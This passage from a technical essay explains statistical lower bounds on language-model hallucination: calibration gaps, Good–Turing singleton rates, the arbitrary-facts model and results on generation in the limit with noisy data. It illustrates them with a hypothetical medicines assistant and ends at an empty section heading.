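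The best-known evidence on how calibration changes after pretraining is a pair of plots for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023. On four-option multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its success rates well after pretraining, but less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots to illustrate that calibration is a property of pretrained models that later training may not preserve. However, the plots do not measure δ for open-ended answers, and they can't show that the loss of calibration is what reduced errors.

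The theorem implies that a generator that never errs must have a calibration gap δ of at least 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E|. In the example with 10% unknown questions, this minimum is 7.98 points.

### Adding false records

Theorem 1 assumes clean data. Kalai and colleagues do not formally treat "garbage in, garbage out" because they consider the parallel with classification self-evident. The following extension is an original, unpublished derivation that changes one step of the proof.

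When some records are false, the training distribution's probability below the threshold has two parts. One is b, now the probability that a record is true and lies below the threshold. The other, f, is the probability that a record is false and lies below it. The counting above the threshold doesn't use the training data, so it stays the same. Below the threshold, b + f takes the place of b:

error rate ≥ a + b + f − |V|/|E| − δ

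The new term f is the total training probability of the false records to which the generator assigns low probability. A calibrated generator must give its low-probability outputs as much total probability as they have in the training data, and that total includes the probability of scattered mistakes.

Suppose 2% of the records on every question are random slips, spread over the 99 wrong answers. The first assistant in the table copies its data, including the slips, on the questions it knows, and still guesses evenly on the others. All the slips lie below the threshold, so f is 2%. b falls from 10% to 9.8%, because 2% of the records on the unknown questions are no longer true. With a and δ still zero, the bound rises from 7.98% to 9.78%, and the actual error rate rises from 9.9% to 11.7%. Slips on the unknown questions add no errors, because the assistant was already guessing there.

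False records don't raise the bound if the generator gives them probabilities above the threshold. On the contested questions of the two-worlds example, a copier gives each of the two answers 50%, far above the threshold, so f is zero. The copier still errs half of the time on these questions, so the copying bound is the better tool there. False data usually make models worse, but they can lower this bound. If every false record lies above the threshold, b may shrink while f stays at zero.

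A generator that always gives the most common answer avoids the lower bound because of the δ term. When the errors in the data are random slips on questions the generator knows, it gives the false answers no probability, while the data give them 2%. Its calibration gap δ is therefore 2 percentage points, which cancels f exactly.

The audit of 2,000 records can be used to estimate f, provided the assistant did not train on those records. If 40 of them are false, and the assistant gives 30 of these false answers a probability of at most 1.01% each, f is about 30/2,000, or 1.5%.

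The valid half of the standard 50/50 test on such data should contain only true records. Then b equals (1 − η) times the share of those records that the judge rejects.

### Models too weak for the task

A judge can also fail because the model cannot represent the difference between valid answers and errors, however much data it gets. Theorem 4 covers this case for questions with exactly one valid answer, so abstaining counts as an error. Let C be the number of choices, or the smallest such number if questions differ. Then

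error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × best achievable misclassification rate

The last factor is the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the same family can reach at any threshold. If every model in the family gets at least 10% of the is-it-valid test wrong, whatever the threshold, the lower bound on generation error is 10% with two choices and 19.8% with 100.

In the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this by choosing the threshold at random between 0 and 1. The judge then accepts each answer with exactly the probability that the generator gives it. It rejects the correct answer as often as the generator errs. It accepts a randomly picked error, on average, at no more than 1/(C − 1) of that rate. Since each half of the test counts equally, the average misclassification rate is at most

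½ × error rate × (1 + 1/(C − 1))

At least one threshold does no worse than the average, so the best achievable rate can't exceed this value either. Solving for the error rate gives the theorem.

This bound doesn't contain δ, so it holds even for uncalibrated models. The proof also doesn't use the training data, so the bound holds whether that data is clean or dirty.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with trigram models, the dominant language models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. Suppose users equally often ask for the end of two sentences:

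- "She lost it and was completely out of…", where "her mind" is valid and "his mind" is an error
- "He lost it and was completely out of…", where it is the other way round

Both beginnings end in "out of", so a trigram model must treat them alike. Its judge either accepts "her mind" after both beginnings or rejects it after both, so it is right once and wrong once. The same is true of "his mind". The misclassification rate is therefore ½ for every trigram model and every threshold. With C = 2, the bound is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

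A direct calculation gives the same result. If the model completes either sentence with "her mind" with probability q and with "his mind" otherwise, it errs with probability 1 − q on the first and q on the second, so its average error is ½ for any q. The model would need a context of eight words to include the pronoun. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10³² possible sequences of that length, far more than any data set could cover.

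Newer models have weaknesses of this kind too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Such models process text in chunks, for example D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and found one D. If the two models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, V3's errors were not due to a lack of data.

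A poor model may also explain invented references to books and articles. Web pages usually mention a real publication several times, so the facts are in the data, but a neural network stores them less reliably than a database would.

### Where the assumptions matter

The theorem needs a finite set of outputs. A model with a limit on the length of its answers meets this condition, because it can produce only finitely many. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound also holds if gibberish is left out of the judge's test but still counts towards the generator's error rate.

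The requirement that errors greatly outnumber valid outputs is more restrictive. With one correct answer and abstention allowed, the correction |V|/|E| depends on the number of possible answers:

| Type of question | Possible answers | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 200% |
| Multiple choice | 4 | 67% |
| Medicines question | 100 | 2.02% |
| Birthday | 365 | 0.55% |

The bound is always useless for the first row and nearly always useless for the second. Theorem 4 covers such questions, but only if the model is not allowed to abstain. Theorem 2 also uses the smallest number of possible errors over all questions, so a single yes-or-no question among millions makes the bound useless for the whole assistant. The remedy is to group the questions by number of possible answers, apply the theorem to each group, and average the results, weighted by how often users ask each type.

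Because the test draws errors uniformly, the bound misses errors concentrated on one tempting answer. Suppose the assistant gives the correct answer to every question with probability 60% and one particular wrong answer with probability 40%. Its judge accepts both. The tempting answer is only one of 99 errors in the test, so the misclassification rate is about 0.5%. Twice that rate is less than the 2.02% correction, so the theorem sets no lower limit on the error of an assistant that is wrong 40% of the time. The assistant's calibration gap is also zero. A judge that does well on this test may therefore be poor at catching the errors that people encounter.

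The version of the theorem with questions also assumes that the training data look like ideal dialogues on the same mix of questions that users ask. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when it doesn't hold.

### Objections and replies

The inequality holds for any generator, whatever the purpose of its training, because the proof derives a judge from the model's probabilities. The model therefore doesn't need to be trained to tell valid statements from invalid ones. This answers one possible objection to OpenAI's account, that a language model learns to write fluent text and nobody trains it to judge validity. Abbott rejects the account ("I don't buy it") in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*.

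Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. They use the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, in which a fact is any statement that the data source can produce, and assume that all statements missing from the data are equally likely to be true. A model that puts any probability on unseen statements then errs with high probability, calibrated or not. If 1 in 100 unseen answers is true, a model that gives unseen answers 10% of the time errs 9.9% of the time on average, like the third assistant in the table. The assumption excludes all reasoning from known facts to new ones, so it suits birthdays much better than arithmetic.

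Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, object that errors have sources other than calibration, which forces a model to put probability on facts it has never seen. They study a closed world in which the training data contain every fact, and ask how much memory a judge needs. They prove that when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, a judge that accepts every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is 6.6 bits for a share of 1% and 10 bits for 0.1%, and no finite number of bits is enough for a share of zero. They found the predicted confident errors in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers. Their result is consistent with Theorem 1, which holds whatever makes the judge fail, and it identifies a cause of failure that better coverage of the facts would not remove.

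The bound is also a poor formula for predicting error rates in practice. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's older bound and considered treating it as an equation with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. Miao and Kearns also note that miscalibration in that bound depends on a true distribution that users often can't observe. The newer δ is easier to estimate because it needs only fresh records from the training source, though outsiders may not have those either.

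Haupt (2025) raises the most important doubt in *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a set of slides for a Stanford seminar. Haupt accepts that δ and |V|/|E| are small but finds it "not quite clear" how convincing the claim is that classification is hard. The objection is fair, because the theorem shows only that errors in classification lead to errors in generation. The difficulty of classification must be shown separately for each task. The trigram example shows it for one obsolete family of models. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive it from the share of questions answered exactly once in the training data.

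## Estimate the errors that come from facts seen once or never

A developer can count the questions that a training set answers exactly once to estimate how often users will ask questions that it doesn't answer, even though nobody can list those unanswered questions. Alan Turing had this idea, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The *missing mass* is the probability that the next example concerns something absent from the training data. Its Good–Turing estimate is the number of items that occur exactly once, divided by the number of examples.

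Suppose a sample of ten records gives the highest daily dose of aspirin three times, ibuprofen three times, metformin twice, and digoxin and lithium once each. Two of the ten records state a fact that appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%.

Removing one record at a time shows why this works. If the removed record is about aspirin, ibuprofen or metformin, another record answers the same question, so only the digoxin and lithium records are new to the other nine. A record picked at random is therefore new to the other nine with a probability of 20%, and an eleventh record should be new to the first ten about as often. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1/N for N records, because nine records leave slightly more unseen than ten.

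Ten records are far too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee from earlier work that, with 95% confidence, an estimate from 100 million records is within 0.05 percentage points of the missing mass. For ten records, the same formula allows an error of more than 100 points. The guarantee doesn't depend on how many questions exist or how common each is, but the records must be independent draws from one source.

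The medicines assistant has 20 million single-record questions among 100 million records, so its singleton rate is 20%. This rate is an estimate of how many users' questions will have no record at all, about one in five. The singletons are used only for this estimate, since the assistant has seen an answer to each and could memorize it.

### Facts without a pattern

A missing record leads to an error only if the assistant can't work out the answer some other way. In the *arbitrary-facts model* of Kalai and colleagues, it never can, because the correct answer to each question is chosen uniformly at random from the possible answers, independently of the answers to other questions. The training source gives the correct answer with a probability that is fixed for each question, and otherwise abstains. Each fact has only one wording. Birthdays fit the model well, because knowing one person's birthday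 doesn't help anyone guess another's.

Theorem 3 states that in this model, whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any question, and δ is the calibration gap. The singleton rate counts questions that exactly one record answers, ignoring abstentions. For the assistant, with 99 possible errors and 100 million records, the bound is

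0.20 − 0.020 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.165 − δ

If its calibration gap is 1 percentage point, the assistant errs at least 15.5% of the time. Large data sets mention capital cities repeatedly, so the singleton rate for these facts is about zero and the theorem gives no bound.

### Drawing the answers after training

The proof rests on one observation. A training method never sees the answer to a missing question, so what it produces can't depend on that answer. The result is the same as if someone drew the correct answer after training had finished. For the assistant, the argument runs like this:

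1. Training ends. The judge built from the assistant now accepts some number k of the 100 possible answers to a missing question.
2. Someone draws the correct answer at random. The judge rejects it with probability 1 − k/100.
3. Of the 99 errors, the judge accepts a share of k/100 on average.
4. The is-it-valid test gives valid answers and errors equal weight, so the judge's misclassification rate is ½ × (1 − k/100 + k/100), which is ½ for every k.

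Every judge performs at chance on missing questions, so the misclassification rate is at least half the missing mass. The reduction from judging to producing turns this into a lower bound on the error rate. The missing mass can't be observed, so the Good–Turing estimate replaces it with the singleton rate, which can be counted from the data.

The term with √N allows for luck, both in the estimate and in the late draws, because the assistant might happen to be right about many of them. This luck averages out only if no single missing question makes up a large share of requests. None is likely to, since a question that makes up more than one in 4 million requests will almost certainly have appeared in 100 million records.

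This allowance matters a great deal for smaller data sets. The table gives the bound for questions with 99 possible errors, before subtracting δ.

| Records | Allowance for luck | Bound at a 5% singleton rate | Bound at a 20% singleton rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11.8 points | None | 6.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | None | 13.8% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 1.5% | 16.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 2.5% | 17.5% |

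With one million records, the third term alone is 0.118, or 11.8 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 5% gives no bound. Much of that term arises because the proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues replaces several small terms with larger, simpler ones. Keeping the small terms reduces the 11.8 points to about 2.7, and a 5% singleton rate then gives a bound of 0.2%. For a small data set, it is therefore worth redoing the last steps of the proof before concluding that the theorem gives no useful bound.

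### How close the bound is to the truth

Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner whose error rate is close to the bound. It memorizes every answer it has seen. On a missing question it abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise picks one of the possible answers at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with a probability of at least 99% its error rate is at most

singleton rate − singleton rate/(max|E| + 1) + 13/√N

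where max|E| is the largest number of possible errors for any question. For the assistant this is 0.20 − 0.002 + 0.0013, or about 0.199. No theorem could therefore raise the lower bound for calibrated learners from 16.5% to more than 19.9%. The upper figure belongs to this one idealized learner, and a real assistant that forgets some of its records can do worse.

Kalai and Vempala proved the original version of the result, posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in 2024. In it, the model produces statements instead of answering questions, and has no option to abstain. In its simplest form, the bound is the singleton rate minus three terms: a measure of miscalibration, 7/√N, and 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. The factor of 300 makes the bound useless for the medicines assistant, where the ratio is 1/99 and the last term exceeds 300%. The bound suits statements with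 a vast number of false variants, such as who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of the posts about such lunches appear exactly once, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it reports.

The bound also extends to several types of fact at once, each with its own singleton rate. Separate rates are useful in practice too. An overall rate of 20% could combine 5% for common medicines with 60% for rare ones, and people asking about rare medicines would face most of the errors.

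### When some of the records are false

Theorem 3 assumes clean data, but 2% of the assistant's records are false. The previous section's extension to false records, which is not part of the published theorem, suggests that the 16.5% figure still holds if the false records are random slips. On a missing question, a random wrong answer is as unpredictable as the correct one, so the argument about late draws still applies. On the questions that the data do answer, a calibrated assistant may also reproduce the slips, which would add at most 1.6 points (2% of the remaining 80%).

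False records can also distort the count, because an error on a well-covered question often produces a statement that no other record contains. An auditor who counts unique statements, as in the original version of the theorem, could therefore overstate the singleton rate by up to 2 points. Counting questions instead of statements avoids this.

### How many examples a task needs

A task's sample complexity depends on how patterned its answers are. For yes-or-no tasks, the usual measure is the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*. It is the largest number of inputs on which a family of rules can produce every possible combination of yes and no.

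Rules of the form "any dose above x is unsafe" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can classify the lower of two doses as unsafe and the higher one as safe. If a table lists one million pairs of medicines, and there is no pattern to which pairs are safe to combine, its VC dimension is one million, because every combination of answers is possible.

Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the classical lower bound in 1989. To reach an error rate of at most ε with 99% confidence, where ε is no more than 1/8 and the VC dimension is d, a learner may need more than

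(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples, even if all of them are correct. For an error rate of 1%, the table of pairs may need more than 3.1 million. The dose rule needs only 459. A learner that sets its limit at the lowest dose it has seen marked unsafe is off by more than 1% only if no example fell in the 1% of cases just above the true limit, and the probability of that is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, slightly less than 1%.

The classical proof uses the same construction as Theorem 3. It puts most of the probability on one input and spreads the rest thinly over the others. The learner can do no better than guess at random the label of a rare input until it sees an example of that input, so its expected error is at least half of the missing mass. Kalai and colleagues therefore describe arbitrary facts as a case of high VC dimension. Random noise in the examples further increases the number of examples needed.

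### When a few questions are very common

The classical bound is for the worst-case distribution of inputs. In real data, some questions are far more common than others, and the missing mass depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common questions to the rarest.

Suppose question frequencies follow a power law with exponent 2, so the question at rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i². After N records, questions beyond a rank of about 0.8√N have less than one record each on average. Questions beyond rank r together make up about 0.6/r of the total frequency, so the missing mass shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Adding up the exact probabilities gives a missing mass of about 0.69/√N, which falls tenfold when there are a hundred times as many records.

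With an exponent of 1.1, rare questions make up much more of the total probability, and the missing mass falls only as 1/N^0.09. The table compares the two cases.

| Records | Missing mass, exponent 2 | Missing mass, exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.069% | 32% |
| 100 million | 0.0069% | 21% |
| 10 billion | 0.00069% | 14% |

The assistant's 20% is close to the second case. Its developer would need 10 billion records to reduce the missing mass to about 14%. In the first case, the missing mass is already so small that Theorem 3 gives no bound for questions with 99 possible errors.

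Kalai and Vempala mention that in power-law data a constant fraction of the distinct entities often appears exactly once, however large the data set grows. This fraction is easy to confuse with the singleton rate, which is a share of all records. With exponent 2, about half of the distinct questions have a single record at every data set size, but in a data set of 100 million records they make up only 0.007% of the records. An auditor who divides by the number of distinct questions would report a singleton rate of about 50% instead of 0.007%.

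### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns tested the older bound in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence only from the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. They could set the singleton rate anywhere between 0% and 100% by copying some facts more often than others before drawing the training sample. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%.

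An error rate of half the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration rose along with that rate. The cause of the change in error rate is less clear, because heavy copying probably also left fewer distinct films in the training sample. A bigram model makes errors by splicing one film's record into another's, so with fewer films it would make fewer errors even if the sample contained every fact.

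Miao and Kearns next held the singleton rate fixed and made the bigram models less calibrated by counting a small part of the training data twice. When they counted 312 of 5,000 records twice, the share of false output halved in some cases. Counting all the records twice had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

They also fine-tuned larger language models on synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer false statements. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, they trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same but would have kept improving without the repetition.

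In GPT-2, the same late repetition increased false statements, while repetition at the start of training reduced them by 8–10%. In T5 models, early repetition didn't change the final rate of false statements. Developers therefore can't rely on repetition without testing it on their own model. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may output the repeated facts disproportionately often.

Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as largely confirming the link between hallucination, singletons and calibration. The check was not entirely independent. The journal version lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech. These match the initials and institutions of the two people who proved the original bound.

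Miao and Kearns derived a version of the bound for use outside the laboratory, which doesn't require the true distribution. It replaces miscalibration with √(D/2), plus an allowance for sampling. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the frequencies in the training data and the model's probabilities. It is calculated after grouping statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities. A divergence of 0.02 lowers the bound by 10 points.

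### Counting novel outputs

A developer who has the training data can also avoid calibration altogether. Das and Srivastava define a model's *innovation rate* as the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. Their May 2026 preprint bounds the error rate by it, under the assumption already described, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let K be the largest possible number of facts, and |U| the number of statements missing from the data. For any c between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − c:

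error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(c × |U|))

If unseen statements outnumber facts by 1,000 to one, a model that produces something new 20% of the time errs at least 18% of the time, with 99% confidence. If the ratio is only 100 to one, as for the medicines questions, the 18% bound holds with 90% confidence, and at 99% confidence the bound falls to zero.

A second theorem covers the highest confidence levels, but its bound is only the innovation rate divided by K + 1. With a million facts and an innovation rate of 20%, the bound is 0.00002%. This shows that the error rate is above zero, but it is too small to be much use for estimating that rate.

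A program can easily measure the innovation rate by searching the training data for each output, but it is still unknown whether this rate tracks factual errors in large models. Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the innovation rate closely followed the hallucination rate. However, the human and machine judges decided only whether a text could be a review, and nobody checked whether it was true. Such small models often produce garbled sentences when they depart from their data, so the test mainly measured fluency.

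### Where the arbitrary-facts model breaks down

Many answers follow from other facts. A child's dose may be a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and an assistant that has learned the rule can answer for a weight it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala leave such systematic facts out of their model and see no statistical reason why a language model should get them wrong. Facts may also overlap. A record that someone ate at a restaurant last Tuesday establishes that she has eaten there at least once. The singleton rate should therefore include only questions whose answers nobody could derive from the rest of the data.

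The theorem may not give a useful bound when the assistant has partial knowledge. Suppose the assistant can narrow every missing question down to two equally likely answers. If it guesses between them, it errs on half of the missing 20%, or 10% of all questions. The bound of 16.5% no longer applies, because it assumes 100 equally likely answers. Applying the theorem to the two remaining answers gives no useful bound either, because the correction for a single possible error is 200%.

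Rewording inflates the count of singletons. If 10 million of the assistant's 20 million singletons are really 5 million questions in two different wordings, the true singleton rate is 10% and the bound falls from 16.5% to 6.5%. Verbatim copies have the opposite effect. If someone duplicated every record, the singleton rate would drop to zero, but the data would contain no new facts. The auditor should remove copies of the same record and keep separate records that happen to agree. If the auditor removed every repeated answer, each remaining question would be a singleton and the estimated missing mass would be 100%.

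The theorem also doesn't cover an assistant that looks up answers in an outside source, because such an assistant can use more information than its N training records contain. If the approved product information answers three-quarters of the missing questions and the assistant always consults it, about 5% of users' questions remain unanswered. A database built only from the training records leaves the missing mass at 20%, but Kalai and Vempala think one could still help the model recall facts from the training data.

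## Check whether more data would remove the errors

As records accumulate, the missing mass falls and random mistakes in the records become easier to correct by majority vote. A developer who plans to buy more records needs to know whether the generator's errors would keep falling towards zero or level off above it. Theorists study this by asking whether a generator given unlimited examples ever stops making errors.

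### A game with unlimited examples

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between a generator and an adversary. Both players know a list of candidate *languages*, each an infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language, whose strings are the valid outputs, and names its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string comes up eventually. After each one, the generator must output a string that the adversary hasn't named yet, and nobody tells it whether its output was valid. The generator *generates in the limit* if, from some step on, all its outputs are valid.

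Suppose a medicine comes in tablets of a single strength, and the valid doses are the multiples of that strength. The strength is an unknown whole number of milligrams, so the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on. The adversary names 30 and 45 milligrams as valid doses. The strength must divide both, so it is 1, 3, 5 or 15. A dose of 60 milligrams is valid in all four cases, so the generator can output it without knowing the strength.

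Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this approach works for any finite list of candidates after a number of examples that one can calculate in advance. With an infinite list, the remaining candidates may have no unseen string in common, so the generator sometimes has to output a string that might be wrong.

### Why some generator always succeeds

The main theorem covers every *countable* collection of languages, meaning any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the numbering never ends. All the languages that computer programs can list form such a collection.

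The obvious method, using the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far, can keep producing errors however many examples it sees. In the tablet example, the first candidate is the multiples of 1, which include every whole number. No example will ever rule it out, so the generator may go on proposing 31 or 32 milligrams when each tablet contains 3.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method favours smaller languages. They call a candidate *critical* if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, the generator uses the last critical language among the first t candidates.

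Suppose the tablets contain 3 milligrams, and the first 15 examples are all multiples of 15, including 30 and 45. The multiples of 1, 3, 5 and 15 remain as candidates. The multiples of 5 aren't critical, because some of them are not multiples of 3. The multiples of 15 are critical and come last, so the generator outputs them, and all of them are valid. When the adversary names 12, the multiples of 5 and 15 are no longer candidates, and the generator switches to the multiples of 3.

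The general proof has two steps:

1. If an earlier candidate lacks some valid string, it drops out when the adversary names that string. Only finitely many candidates come before the true language, so after some step all those still in the game contain the whole true language. From then on, the true language is critical.
2. Any critical candidate further down the list is a subset of the true language, by definition. The last critical candidate therefore contains only valid strings.

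The theorem doesn't limit how long the errors can continue, because the adversary can hold back a decisive string for as long as he likes. The generator also can't detect when it has made its last error. So a developer with 100 million records can't use the theorem to estimate how many errors to expect.

### The price in breadth

Before the adversary named 12, the generator in the tablet example produced only a fifth of the valid doses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their method tends to produce too much at first, including errors, and too little later. They asked whether any method could avoid both problems.

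Whether more data would remove the errors depends on how much of the language the generator must cover. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) considers the set of strings a generator can produce at each step. *Exact breadth* requires that, from some step on, this set contains every unseen valid string and no errors. The paper proves that this is possible only if a learner could also identify the true language among the candidates. *Approximate breadth* lets the generator miss finitely many valid strings at each step. This is possible for somewhat more collections of candidate languages, but still not for the regular languages, which are far simpler than human language.

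A catalogue of infinitely many products, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, illustrates the difference. Either all the products are on sale or exactly one is not. The adversary names products that are on sale.

- Exact breadth is impossible. The adversary can skip product 7 until the generator stops offering it, then name it and skip another product. In the end he has named every product, but the generator has left out a valid one again and again.
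- Approximate breadth is possible. At step t, the generator offers all unseen products numbered above t. Once t has passed the number of the missing product, it makes no errors, and it never leaves out more than t products.

In other families even approximate breadth is impossible. Suppose the language is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upwards. The adversary names 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator stops producing negative numbers, which it must do in case the language starts at 0. The adversary then names −1 and continues upwards until the generator stops producing anything below −1, and so on. Every integer is eventually named, but the generator has repeatedly left out infinitely many valid ones. Avoiding errors without breadth is easy here, because a number larger than any example is always valid.

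An earlier paper, *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), proved a similar trade-off for examples drawn at random. It applies to any generator that builds text piece by piece, as current language models do. If a learner can't work out the true language, no such generator can reliably combine exact breadth with validity, however many examples it gets. If breadth isn't required, there is a generator whose probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples.

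In this result, a generator fails if it can produce even one error, however rarely. For example, a catalogue might list one million products, at most one of which is off sale, and the records might name 900,000 of those on sale. A generator that picks one of the other 100,000 at random errs at most 0.001% of the time, but it counts as a failure just like one that errs half the time. The trade-off therefore sets no lower bound on the error rate.

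Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proposed a milder measure of breadth, the share of valid strings that the generator outputs during the game. Their first method guaranteed a share of one-eighth for every countable collection. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a newer method by Kleinberg and Wei guarantees half. No method can guarantee more, because the adversary can name half of the valid strings first, and the generator gets no credit for those.

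Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every countable collection, a model can achieve full breadth if its training data also contain errors labelled as errors. A candidate that is too large is ruled out as soon as one of its errors appears, so the obvious method of going down the list of candidates until one fits the data now works. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could supply these labelled errors.

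### When some examples are false

So far, every example has been valid. Raman and Raman (2025) let the adversary insert finitely many false strings and proved that generation in the limit remains possible for every countable collection. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that also lets the adversary leave out finitely many valid strings. The proof expands the list of candidates to include every variant that differs from a candidate by finitely many strings. The longer list is still countable, and the faulty data list exactly the strings in one of the variants, so the original theorem applies. Each false string eventually appears among the examples, and after that the generator is not allowed to output it.

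Mehrotra and colleagues also prove that if a method can guarantee some share of the valid strings with clean data, the same share can be guaranteed in this case. With Kleinberg and Wei's newer method, that share is half.

In these results, the step of the last error may depend on the order of the examples. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (Li and Zhang, 2026) examines the stricter requirement that it not depend on the order. Under this requirement, a single false string makes generation impossible for some collections. But if generation from a collection is possible with one false string, it is possible with any fixed number of them. The collections for which a single false string makes generation impossible are all uncountable, meaning too large to put in a numbered list, so this result has little bearing on practice.

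#### A shrinking share

False examples may also keep appearing forever but become rarer. If 1,000 of the first million records are false and 10,000 of the first 100 million are, their share falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that errors can still stop for every countable collection if this share shrinks to zero, even if the adversary also leaves out infinitely many valid strings.

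A single contradicting example no longer rules out a candidate, so the generator gives each candidate a tolerance. The first may disagree with up to a quarter of the examples, the second with up to an eighth, the third with up to a sixteenth, and so on. A candidate that exceeds its tolerance moves down in priority. The true language eventually stays within its tolerance, however small that is, because the share of false examples shrinks to zero. The tolerances add up to one half, so any group of candidates within their tolerances has at least half of the examples in common. The generator can therefore output strings that belong to all of them.

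But breadth can disappear completely. Suppose the valid strings are either all whole numbers from 1 up or only the primes. The adversary lists mostly primes and includes other numbers less and less often, but every number eventually appears. This is a perfect listing of all the numbers, and also a listing of the primes with a shrinking share of false examples. To avoid errors in both cases, the generator must output only primes. If all the numbers are valid, it covers a zero share of them, because primes become ever rarer among larger numbers.

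A generator can regain some breadth if the adversary can't present unusual strings too early. Mehrotra and colleagues put the strings of each language in a fixed order, which one can think of as running from easy to hard. They require that the nth example, if valid, be among the first M × n strings. They compare this rule to the common practice of training models on easier material first. With M = 2, a generator can output nearly a quarter of the valid strings over the course of the game. The stream of primes breaks the rule for every M, because the nth prime eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n.

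#### A constant share

If 2% of the examples are false at every stage, then for some collections of candidates, no generator is guaranteed to stop making errors. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that errors can stop only if every finite group of candidates that could each explain the data with at most 2% false examples has infinitely many strings in common.

Any list of fewer than 50 candidates meets this condition. At most 2% of the examples are invalid under each candidate, so with 49 candidates at most 98% are invalid under at least one, and at least 2% are valid under all of them. Mehrotra and colleagues also allow a list of exactly 50, but the following case, modified from their example, shows that 50 can be too many.

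A factory numbers its batches of a medicine 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. The valid outputs are the numbers of the sound batches. The first 50 batches are sound. After that, 50 machines take turns making batches, and one faulty machine spoils every batch it makes. The records list every batch, in order, as sound.

1. Whichever machine is faulty, at most 2% of the records are false at every stage, so the records fit all 50 possibilities.
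2. Only the first 50 batches are sound in all 50 cases, and the records soon name all of these. The generator then has to output later ones.
3. Each later batch is an error in exactly one of the 50 cases. The generator's error rates in the 50 cases therefore add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 2% or more.

A generator that names batches from each of the 50 machines in turn has an error rate of 2% whichever machine is faulty. One that names only batches from the first machine always errs if that machine is faulty and never errs in the other 49 cases. This is the two-worlds argument with 50 worlds, so more records don't help.

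The table summarizes what some generator can guarantee for every countable collection. Breadth is the share of valid strings that the generator outputs during the game.

| False examples | Can errors always stop? | Guaranteed breadth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | One half |
| Finitely many | Yes | One half |
| A share that shrinks to zero | Yes | None |
| A constant share | No | None |

If new records come from the same sources as the old ones, 2% of them will still be false, so the medicines assistant belongs in the last row. To move it up a row, the developer would have to clean new data more and more thoroughly as the data set grows. The table describes the worst case, as in the factory, where each batch has only one record. When a question has many records, a majority vote can still remove random slips.

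### Counting the errors

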